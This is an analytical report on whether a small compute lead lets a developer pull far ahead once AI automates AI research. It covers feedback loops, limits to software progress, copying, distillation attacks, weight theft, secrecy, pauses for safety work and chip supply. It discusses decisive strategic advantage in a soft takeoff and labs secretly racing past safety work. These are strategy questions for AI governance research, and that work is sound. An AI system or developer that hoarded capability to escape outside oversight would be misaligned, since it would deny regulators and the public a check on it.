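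Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability* reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value depended on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from other changes. Tadepalli gives the 2.6 figure a sixth of the weight in his average. If he had used it alone, his estimate of the returns on efficiency would have been about 0.1, and A's software lead would hardly have grown.

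Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula. Let T be the compute for a training run and A* the quality of the available algorithms, and suppose that:

capability = min(A*, T) × T

Better algorithms help until A* reaches T. After that, the available compute limits capability, which stays at T². A company with a fixed stock of chips would stop improving at that point, however many automated researchers it had.

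Under the same formula, A would gain more than B from an identical discovery. If B has 100 units of compute, its capability can't exceed 10,000. A has 120 units and can reach 14,400, so a 20 percent lead in compute becomes a 44 percent lead in capability. A tenfold lead would become a hundredfold one. B couldn't remove this advantage by copying A's algorithms, because it would still lack the compute to use them fully.

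The effect is probably much smaller in practice for developers as close as A and B. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from Gundlach's group that efficiency in the main phase of training grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If those scales are a factor of 10,000 apart and the benefit rises by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, A would gain about 1 percent a year over B from the same discoveries. A developer with ten times B's compute would gain about 14 percent.

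Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why progress might continue with fixed compute. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute made those methods worth finding. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from the historical record how well this would work, because the leading companies have never had to try it.

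### How far software could improve

If r is above 1, the size of A's lead also depends on how long progress can accelerate before software nears its limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts those limits at a million to ten thousand trillion times the efficiency of the first AI able to automate research (6 to 16 orders of magnitude).

About four orders of magnitude of Forethought's estimate come from a comparison with people, who learn using far less computation than Forethought expects such an AI to need. The rest would have to come from learning more efficiently than people do, for example with better data. Forethought calls the distance to the limit a "massive" uncertainty and says its estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

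Forethought simulates progress with the workforce from its interviews, which does 900 times as much labour as the human staff. It assumes that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After allowing for limited experiment compute, it gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. The simulation gives the following chances of compressing years of AI progress into a shorter time:

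| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These are years of total progress, about half of which has come from extra compute. The simulation holds compute fixed, so three years of total progress would require six years' worth of software progress at the usual rate.

Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently software uses it. If B made three years of progress at a steady pace over one year and ended the year a month behind A, A's software would then be about 1.9 times as efficient as B's. If B instead made ten years of progress in that year and ended it the same month behind, the ratio would be about 9.

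Forethought's median case doesn't accelerate for long. Its model lowers r a little with every doubling, and r reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With a limit ten orders of magnitude away and λ at 0.5, A's software lead would peak at about 1.9 about four months after automation, when B would be about ten days behind. An r near the top of Forethought's range would produce a far larger gap.

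Others think the limits are much closer. Forethought cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as doubting that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If software could improve only tenfold, A's would never be more than 1.3 times as efficient as B's, even if r were 1.5. A high r therefore gives A a large lead only if software can still improve a lot.

### The feedback loop in 2026

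AI doesn't yet do all the research, so doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gap using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They find that one extra point corresponds to about 15 percent more efficient software. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. With r at about 1, progress can keep accelerating on its own only if each extra point also raises research effort by more than 15 percent.

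The best available figures suggest that engineers become about 9 percent more productive with each point that AI models gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower.

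Their threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out the loop becoming strong enough soon, since newer models seem to add more to research per point than older ones did.

The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic employees later reported to METR might be enough. If the model they used scored no more than seven points above the models behind the fourfold figure, productivity rose by more than 15 percent per point between the two. But the 12-fold figure is also self-reported, and research needs chips as well as labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making staff 12 times as productive raises total effort only about 2.3-fold.

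METR measured a near-doubling of Anthropic's pace, but Anthropic's spending on compute nearly quadrupled in a year. The measurement therefore doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, which would require the acceleration to continue without new chips or staff.

Some direct evidence also suggests that AI agents run out of research ideas sooner than people do. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. If agents at A and B behaved like this, A could spend 20 percent more on them and gain almost nothing.

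AI may also speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would then stall, and B would catch up with A when it reached the same limit.

For now, the feedback loop seems too weak to turn A's compute lead into a runaway software lead. If the estimate of 9 percent a point is right, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half. If r is also 1, both developers have the same staff, and salaries are a third of research spending, A's software would eventually be about 1.3 times as efficient as B's. If doubling efficiency came to raise research effort by 75 percent, that ratio would eventually reach about 1.9. If it came to double research effort, as full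 automation would allow, the ratio would keep growing.

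## How much of a lead leaks to followers

In the growth model, B never learns anything from A. If B can copy A, A's lead may shrink even though feedback tends to enlarge it. But copying narrows the gap only if B gains more from it than A does. A method published in a paper helps both developers, and B's own discoveries can leak to A.

Leakage can erase the software lead A gained from its extra compute, but not the compute lead itself. If B learned every method on the day A found it, the two would have identical software, but A would still have 20 percent more chips to run it on.

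### Invention and imitation

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using it better. One way would be to invent better methods than the leaders do, which a shortage of chips can encourage. DeepSeek, for example, developed both a way to cut the memory a running model needs and a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that uses less compute. A small developer can also try a risky design, because it loses less compute if the run fails.

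But the leaders have advantages too. They can test more ideas, and they pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Google developed the transformer, and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI concludes that developers with more compute have the advantage in invention, if anyone does. The growth model already includes this advantage for A and B, since B makes the same discoveries as A but a little later.

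Followers can also copy the leader's methods, and they can start with very little information, because knowing that something works is a reason to assign people to it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's model used about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

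Seven months is quick by today's standards, but if research ran ten times as fast, in that time the leader would make almost six years of progress at the present rate. B's automated researchers would also work out A's methods faster than people could, but not every step would speed up equally. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. Copying also hasn't replaced research so far. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

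Epoch AI also doubts that imitation favours the follower much, because leaders read their rivals' papers too. This argument is reasonable for developers who publish, but weaker when both sides keep secrets, because the developer that knows more has more to lose from an equal exchange. Even so, B gains little from copying A. It is about a month behind after a year, so a copied method saves it at most about a month of research.

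### Training on the leader's outputs

A follower can also put large numbers of questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a rival's model favours the follower, since the leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers.

Epoch AI has only patchy evidence on how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, the smaller models needed several times less training compute to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science, and a hundredth or less of the compute on a mathematics test. But results on a few benchmarks can overstate a distilled model's general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on a range of tests with a sixth of the training data.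 Distillation was only part of its training, so this sixfold saving in data is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

Distillation loses much of the ability when the student model is small. R1 scored 71.5 percent on the science test, while a student with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Followers still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get models that reason well across many kinds of task. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

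Distillation changes the earlier estimate that a 20 percent compute lead is worth ten to twenty days. That estimate was based on developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute, who trail by four to eight months. If distillation helped them as much as tripling their compute, their lag would reflect an effective gap of 3.3 times instead of ten, and each doubling of compute would be worth more time. By the same crude method, A's 20 percent lead would then be worth two and a half to five weeks if B couldn't distil A's models. The growth model gave about a month after a year, so the two estimates roughly agree.

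Distillation has grown quickly. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By the autumn, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

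The accusers have an interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check the counts. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described in the article, found that mainstream industry uses distillation. The article adds that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips.

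A leader can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The methods seem to do little harm to honest customers. Anthropic puts false alarms at less than 0.1 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

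Even a cut of 90 to 99 percent may leave followers enough tokens to distil a model. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and a cut of that size would leave 1 to 10 billion. About 4 billion are enough to distil R1. The remaining tokens might be less useful, however, because Anthropic concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning, which is especially useful for training.

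Followers can also switch to another developer's models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes reports that the two companies turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened access. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for them. If the reports are right, how much leaks depends on the least protected of the good models on sale, and B could still learn from a third developer's models even if A protected its own perfectly.

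### Staff moves and theft

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of methods with them. Some move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move from universities and small companies to the leaders, which pay more. Epoch AI therefore sees no strong advantage for followers from these moves. Staff moves between A and B probably help B somewhat, because people leaving A know slightly more than people leaving B.

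Theft would be much more abrupt. If B stole the weights of A's best model, it could run A's automated researchers on its own chips the same day. In the growth model, B's lag would fall to zero and then grow again by two or three days a month, because A would still have more compute. A theft every six months would keep the lag below about 16 days. B might need to steal methods as well as weights, since a finished model doesn't contain full instructions for training the next one.

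Theft is the most one-sided way for a lead to leak, because it hardly ever helps the leader. Estimates of how often it will succeed are guesses, because a company may not find out that its weights were stolen and the thief has every reason to keep quiet.

### A follower that closes part of the gap each month

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan combines a follower's own research and everything it learns from the leader in one equation. His leader and follower are countries. He measures their capability on an index that starts at 0, when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, and ends at 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. With F for the leader's capability and F_B for the follower's, the follower's speed is:

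dF_B/dt = a e^(γt) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at pace a and grows at rate γ as the follower adds compute. The function φ represents the help that research gets from AI, which makes research ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. The second term is diffusion, through which the follower closes a share δ of the gap each month. It falls to zero if the follower takes the lead.

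Nobody has measured δ. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Gan finds the values of a and δ that fit both judgments. With those values, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, and the last part of the distance depends on its own slow research. A catch-up time much longer than the lag therefore implies that the follower relied heavily on diffusion. In a simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lag is four months, but only 58 percent if it is eight. The 81 percent figure follows from two assumed numbers, and Gan presents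 the calibration as illustrative.

Gan's calibration also makes the follower very weak, with its own research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. At λ = 0.5, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do about a third as much research as the leader, compared with 13 percent in Gan's calibration. To have the same lag, it would need diffusion to supply a smaller share of its progress, perhaps a little over half.

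A and B are closer to another of his cases, in which the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in 4.4 months, even with no diffusion. This takes less than six months because compute keeps growing, so the follower makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had. Any copying would shorten the time further.

If the leader keeps moving, the gap tends towards a level at which diffusion exactly offsets the leader's extra speed:

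steady gap = (leader's speed − follower's own speed) ÷ δ

Gan's starting values give (0.0123 − 0.0016) ÷ 0.106, or about 0.10. The table shows how this result changes if research gets ten times faster. It uses constant speeds, although speeds rise over time in Gan's full model.

| | Steady gap | Time to cover half the distance to it | Follower's lag at the steady gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting values | 0.10 | 6.5 months | 8.2 months |
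| Research ten times faster at both | 1.0 | 6.5 months | 8.2 months |
| Research and diffusion both ten times faster | 0.10 | 20 days | 25 days |

A gap of 1.0 spans the whole index. In the second row, the follower's AI would only just be able to automate engineering when the leader's was better than any human scientist. The gap wouldn't get that large, because the leader would reach the top of the index in about eight months. By then, the gap would have grown from Gan's initial 0.06 to about 0.6.

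The lag in months is the same in the first two rows, so a follower could stay eight months behind and still fall ten times as far behind in capability. Faster diffusion would prevent this. Some diffusion probably would speed up, since automated researchers can study a rival's product and work out its methods much faster than people can. But companies would still hire, and spies would still recruit insiders, at human speed. The true result probably lies between the last two rows.

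The same reasoning applies to A and B. Suppose they start level and B closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, with the gap measured in doublings of software efficiency. As before, A has 20 percent more compute, λ is 0.5, and B's software initially takes about two months to double.

| | A's software ÷ B's without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1, after 12 months | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| r = 1, after 24 months | 2.15 | 1.32 |
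| r = 1.5, after 12 months | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| r = 1.5, after 15 months | 49 | 9 |

At r = 1, copying keeps the ratio from ever passing 1.35, when it would otherwise grow without limit. At r = 1.5, copying at a fixed rate only delays the runaway, because A's progress eventually outpaces any fixed rate of copying. The copying rate is taken from a scenario about two very unequal countries, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between capping the ratio and delaying the runaway.

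### Hoarding in a gradual takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an early case that secrecy could preserve a lead even if AI progress sped up gradually and at many companies. He was answering the objection that no single project could dominate unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined.

He imagined projects that can either publish each innovation or hoard it. Every project can use all the public innovations as well as its own hoard. The most advanced project is the one with the largest hoard, even if the others discover far more in total. If having more innovations also speeds up research, the leading project's advantage grows.

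Kokotajlo expected hoarding to work because leaks and spying would not speed up along with research, since the people and companies involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also thought the leading companies could live on investors' money for about five years without selling their best work, so they might "go quiet". He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate the rest.

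*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects an earlier argument by the same author, which confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If most of the leader's progress comes from public ideas, its lead in months shrinks when public research accelerates, because its followers accelerate too. Suppose the leader, A, finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries, and has hoarded a year's worth of progress. If public ideas then make everyone ten times as fast, a follower, B, needs only about five weeks to cover the same ground.

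Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but still thought that a lead of a few months to a few years could be decisive in a fast-moving world. He now thought such a lead would be hard to keep if many projects contributed to progress. He suggested that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. When a commenter argued that leaks would lag behind research, he agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

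The correction depends on how much of A's progress is public. The review's example of 90 percent was reasonable when it was written. But a developer with millions of automated researchers might find most of its new ideas itself and publish few of them. Its lead in months would then stop shrinking, and the original worry would return in a modified form, because A would stay a fixed number of months ahead while each month contained more and more progress.

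### Secrecy once AI does the research

Automation removes some of the ways secrets get out. Fewer people need to understand how the best model works, and B can't hire away A's AI systems the way it could hire away human researchers. A can also keep the model to itself. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only 20 percent expected them to release such models to the public. Companies could also sell weaker versions and keep the full ones for themselves, as the study notes.

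Holding models back works especially well against a close rival. Suppose A releases each model three months after starting to use it internally, and B is one month behind A. B's own models are then better than anything A sells, so B gains nothing from distilling A's. A follower more than three months behind can still learn from A's public models, but it gets them three months later. If diffusion in Gan's equation came entirely from released models, a three-month delay would eventually add three months to the follower's lag.

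Automation also makes leaks through theft and sales more damaging. A human expert's knowledge is hard to steal, but an AI researcher is a file that runs equally well on someone else's chips. If A sells its best model, B can use it directly for research. B could then follow the strategy described earlier, waiting for A's third successive model and using it to build a fourth.

Followers have already begun using leaders' models for their own AI research and development. Anthropic claims, according to Infobae, that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and advance its research on model design. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse its own software. Distillation copies a model's current capabilities, while using the model for research speeds up the follower's next discoveries. The leader (A) could cap each customer's usage. To match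 A's research effort with rented AI, the follower (B) would need to rent about as much as A runs for itself, and A would probably notice.

The interviewees also mentioned pressures to release models, such as the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about new capabilities. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other improvements before it released GPT-4, so a delay of that length is realistic, but a delay of several years would cost a company most of its income.

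*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how such a delay affects competition. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a slower speed g, and if AI gets ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms can tacitly agree to keep to speed g, but each sees its rival's progress only after a lag L, when the rival deploys its system.

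In the model, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the lag before its rival can respond and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed. If the lag is six months and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the lead is worth three months of full-speed progress. The rival can't close this gap by racing too, because both firms have the same maximum speed and can't copy each other in the model. A longer lag makes racing more tempting because it produces a larger lead.

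The effect of the lag depends on how dangerous racing is. The firms race whatever the lag if the risk of disaster is low enough, and can hold back whatever the lag if the risk is high enough. In between, they can hold back only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting independent evaluators report on internal models, which would shorten the lag without requiring either firm to release anything. A report of what a model can do would also give B much less to copy than a release would.

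### What a pause costs a leader

In Gan's main calibration, a leader that stops to work on safety has 12 months before the follower passes it. The follower takes that long because it depends on copying, and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. The leader can gain more time by slowing either diffusion or the follower's own research. With constant speeds and a six-month lead, slowing either by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months. In the full model, halving the share of the gap that closes each month adds 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months.

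Gan also finds that a leader that normally uses half its compute to improve capabilities could cut that share to 0.86 percent, instead of stopping completely, and never lose first place, provided both countries' compute grows at the same rate. But it would lose nearly all of its lead and have almost no time to respond if anything went wrong.

A pause also deprives customers of services. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates the loss when a developer first puts all its compute into safety research and then resumes its original development path. The developer's compute doubles every six months, so after a year's delay that path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. In Gan's scenario, the plan with the smallest loss that meets his limits on risk and delay starts with 7.5 months of safety research and gives up 4.1 percent of the value of five years of services.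 A stricter version, for the case in which safety research is less productive, gives up 13 percent and provides no services for the first two years.

A has far less room to stop or slow down than Gan's leader. After a year A is about a month ahead, and if it stopped, B would catch up in about five weeks without copying anything. If A moved more than a sixth of its research compute to safety or to customers, B would do research faster than A and eventually overtake it.

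## Whether shared chip supply holds the leader back

More chips would widen A's small lead over B, but both buy from the same few suppliers, which can't make enough for everyone. This shortage could limit how fast the whole industry grows without keeping each developer's share the same. People who expect leads to stay small often cite the shortage, but they tend to treat these two effects as one.

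Suppose A has 120,000 chips and B has 100,000, and suppliers can make only 110,000 more for the two of them next year.

| Who gets the new chips | A's total | B's total | A's compute ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gets all of them | 120,000 | 210,000 | 0.57 |
| Half each | 175,000 | 155,000 | 1.13 |
| In proportion to current holdings | 180,000 | 150,000 | 1.20 |
| A gets all of them | 230,000 | 100,000 | 2.30 |

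The limit on supply is the same in every row, so it can't tell us which row we will get.

Fixed shares wouldn't keep A and B equally capable either. In the growth model with r = 1, A's software lead over B grows even if A always has exactly 1.2 times B's compute. The next table compares a complete halt in chip supply with a supply that lets both developers double their compute every year. As before, λ is 0.5 and B's software initially doubles in about two months.

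| | No new chips | Both double their compute yearly |
|---|---|---|
| A's software ÷ B's after 12 months | 1.46 | 1.58 |
| A's software ÷ B's after 24 months | 2.15 | 3.0 |
| B's calendar lag after 24 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |

A chip shortage limits the capability gap because it slows both developers. It also means B takes longer to reach A's current level.

### The shortage in late 2026

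TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He expected TSMC to take "a long time" to catch up. Thubron, in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*, adds that factory equipment and power are also in short supply, as is advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

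TSMC is expanding as fast as it can. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) transcribes a call with investors on 15 October, in which Wei said that nearly 20 factories were under construction. He expected annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips, TSMC's newest generation, to more than double in 2027. For the previous generation, a factory in Taiwan should start mass production in the first half of 2027, and another in Taiwan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. TSMC has finished a building for the same generation in Arizona, but it is still installing the equipment and doesn't expect mass production until the third quarter of 2027.

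Memory may be even scarcer. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK hynix, one of the three large manufacturers, told investors in October that it had effectively sold all its HBM and ordinary working memory (DRAM) through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That includes orders still under negotiation. SK hynix (2026) expects the shortage to last through 2030 because the newest memory is hard to make and factories take a long time to build.

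On the same call, managers said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). They warned that more factories wouldn't bring a matching increase in supply, because each generation of memory takes more resources to make. Some customers have switched to shorter stacks so they can build more AI processors with the memory they get.

The evidence on power is less clear. Thubron lists power among the shortages, but TSMC sent its own teams to inspect American data centres and found that the cloud companies were well prepared. SK hynix expects these companies to more than double the electrical capacity they have secured, and to increase their capital spending by over 60 percent in 2027. Chips and memory therefore look more likely than power to limit growth next year. But TSMC and SK hynix both want investors to believe that customers can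 use everything the two companies make.

Rental prices are better evidence about chip supply than suppliers' statements. Since January, rents have risen 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 chips and 35 percent for the older H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These rents rose even though chips normally lose value as they age. But there are some signs of slack. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect that a few AI start-ups have rented more than they can use.

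The supply of compute is still growing. Nvidia expects its revenue to rise about 75 percent in its next fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But Second Thoughts explains that part of the recent growth came from manufacturers switching existing capacity from games and other products to AI. An analyst it cites expects AI to take 69 percent of DRAM capacity in 2027. Once AI uses most of the world's capacity, further growth will depend on new factories.

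### Why factories take years and software takes weeks

Wei said in April that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output (United Daily News, *魏哲家看對手 建廠沒捷徑*, 2026). He was talking about Intel and Tesla, which want to make more chips themselves, and said there were no shortcuts. TSMC also has to order equipment well in advance, because equipment makers are short of capacity too.

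A developer can copy a software improvement to all its machines as soon as the improvement passes its tests. Small changes to a finished model can take days or weeks, and training a new leading model takes about three months. At the recent pace of a doubling every four and a half months, software efficiency would double 8 to 13 times in the time TSMC takes to build a factory and bring it to full output.

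In the earlier runaway example, where software could improve at most a thousandfold, B reached that limit after just over a year. A factory that A paid for on the day it automated research would still be under construction at that point. TSMC can make some extra chips sooner by converting older production lines and wasting fewer wafers (the silicon discs from which it cuts chips), but A and B would both compete for them.

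### Turning better AI into more chips

If A has the better AI, it may be able to buy a larger share of new chips. Its models attract customers, the revenue attracts investors, and A spends the money on chips to build even better models. Second Thoughts describes this loop at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coding agents have brought Anthropic a lot of revenue. Its compute spending nearly quadrupled in a year, which fits the loop, although it also started with fewer chips than OpenAI.

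But some rivals, such as Google and Meta, can pay for chips out of advertising revenue even when their models fall behind. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in all of 2026.

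Developers can also borrow. Nvidia is providing $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. SpaceX, which owns a developer with much weaker models, has arranged $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its data centres, Elon Musk said.

Some of the leader's money even goes to its rivals. SpaceX reported AI revenue of $7.56 billion in October, according to 고, in *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. Anthropic rents SpaceX's data centres for $1.25 billion a month, which would be about half of that revenue if the $7.56 billion covers one quarter. SpaceX can spend this money on chips for its own models.

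Existing contracts slow the loop further. SK hynix has promised more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output to 14 customers, under contracts that run for up to five years and require deposits. Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, $203 billion of it for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028.

Suppose contracts already cover half of next year's chips and give A 12 percent of those chips. To get 18 percent of the whole supply, A has to win 24 percent of the other half. If contracts cover 80 percent, it has to win 42 percent of what is left. A developer that signed early can therefore keep its share for years after its models fall behind. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts cited an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic. Anthropic has since disclosed contracts worth about $800 billion.

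A can't simply outbid everyone else for the rest. Wei would like to charge more but has ruled out abrupt price rises, according to TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* (2026). TSMC plans its capacity with customers years ahead, and Nvidia is honouring existing orders at the agreed prices even though its costs have risen. Suppliers also have a reason to keep several large customers, since a single dominant buyer could demand lower prices.

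Suppliers' rules can also help leaders, particularly American ones, by keeping followers from buying compute on equal terms. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, though it hasn't confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* also describes a rack of Nvidia chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere and reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. At that price, a Chinese developer gets about a fifth as much compute for its money.

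### How quickly shares can change

Suppose A owns 12 percent of the world's AI chips and B owns 10 percent. A's better AI then lets it buy 18 percent of all new chips, 1.5 times its share of existing chips, while B keeps buying 10 percent.

How much this helps A depends on how quickly the world's stock of chips grows. Forethought uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate that the stock doubles about every 12 months, so half the chips at the end of a year are new. Second Thoughts puts the doubling time at 7 months, which would make about 70 percent of them new.

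| Time since A's share of new chips rose | A's share of all chips (12-month doubling) | A's compute ÷ B's | A's share of all chips (7-month doubling) | A's compute ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0% | 1.20 | 12.0% | 1.20 |
| 3 months | 13.0% | 1.30 | 13.5% | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 13.8% | 1.38 | 14.7% | 1.47 |
| 12 months | 15.0% | 1.50 | 16.2% | 1.62 |

A's share of all chips changes more slowly than its share of new ones, because the total includes old chips. If the total number of chips doubles in 12 months, A's overall share rises from 12 to 15 percent in that time, halfway to its 18 percent share of new chips.

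Going from 1.2 to 1.5 times B's compute is still a valuable gain for A. It makes A's research 22 percent faster than B's, up from 9.5 percent at the start. At r = 1, A's software would be about 2.3 times as efficient as B's after the year, compared with 1.6 times if the compute ratio had stayed at 1.2.

However, the table assumes that A starts receiving the extra chips immediately. If other companies have already ordered next year's supply, everything in the table happens a year later. A would then have only its original 20 percent lead during the first year of automated research, which is most of the race in the runaway example. If progress is slower and the race lasts several years, A has time to turn better AI into a much larger compute lead.

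### Getting more compute without new chips

A developer can get more research compute without waiting for a factory to make more chips if it can take compute away from its own customers. The developer with the most customers has the most compute to move. In an earlier example, A used half of its 120,000 chips to serve customers and B used a quarter of its 100,000, so B had 25 percent more research compute. If both stopped serving customers, A's research compute would double and B's would grow by a third, leaving A with 20 percent more than B.

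The leader also has the most to lose by moving compute from customers to research, because customers pay for its next order of chips and its existing contracts still fall due. Even small cuts to the compute that serves customers can cause trouble. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic's attempts to free up compute accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times, and one of these faults took more than a month to fix. A developer might accept a collapse in sales if it expected the decisive research to take six months, but it couldn't afford to if it expected the research to take five years.

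A developer can also rent existing chips instead of waiting for factories to make more. High rents favour whichever developer earns the most from each chip, which may well be the one with the best AI. But there may not be much left to rent. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, expects to sell all of its 2027 capacity, though it benefits if customers rush to buy. B can bid for the same chips, and their owner may be a competitor that later wants them back.

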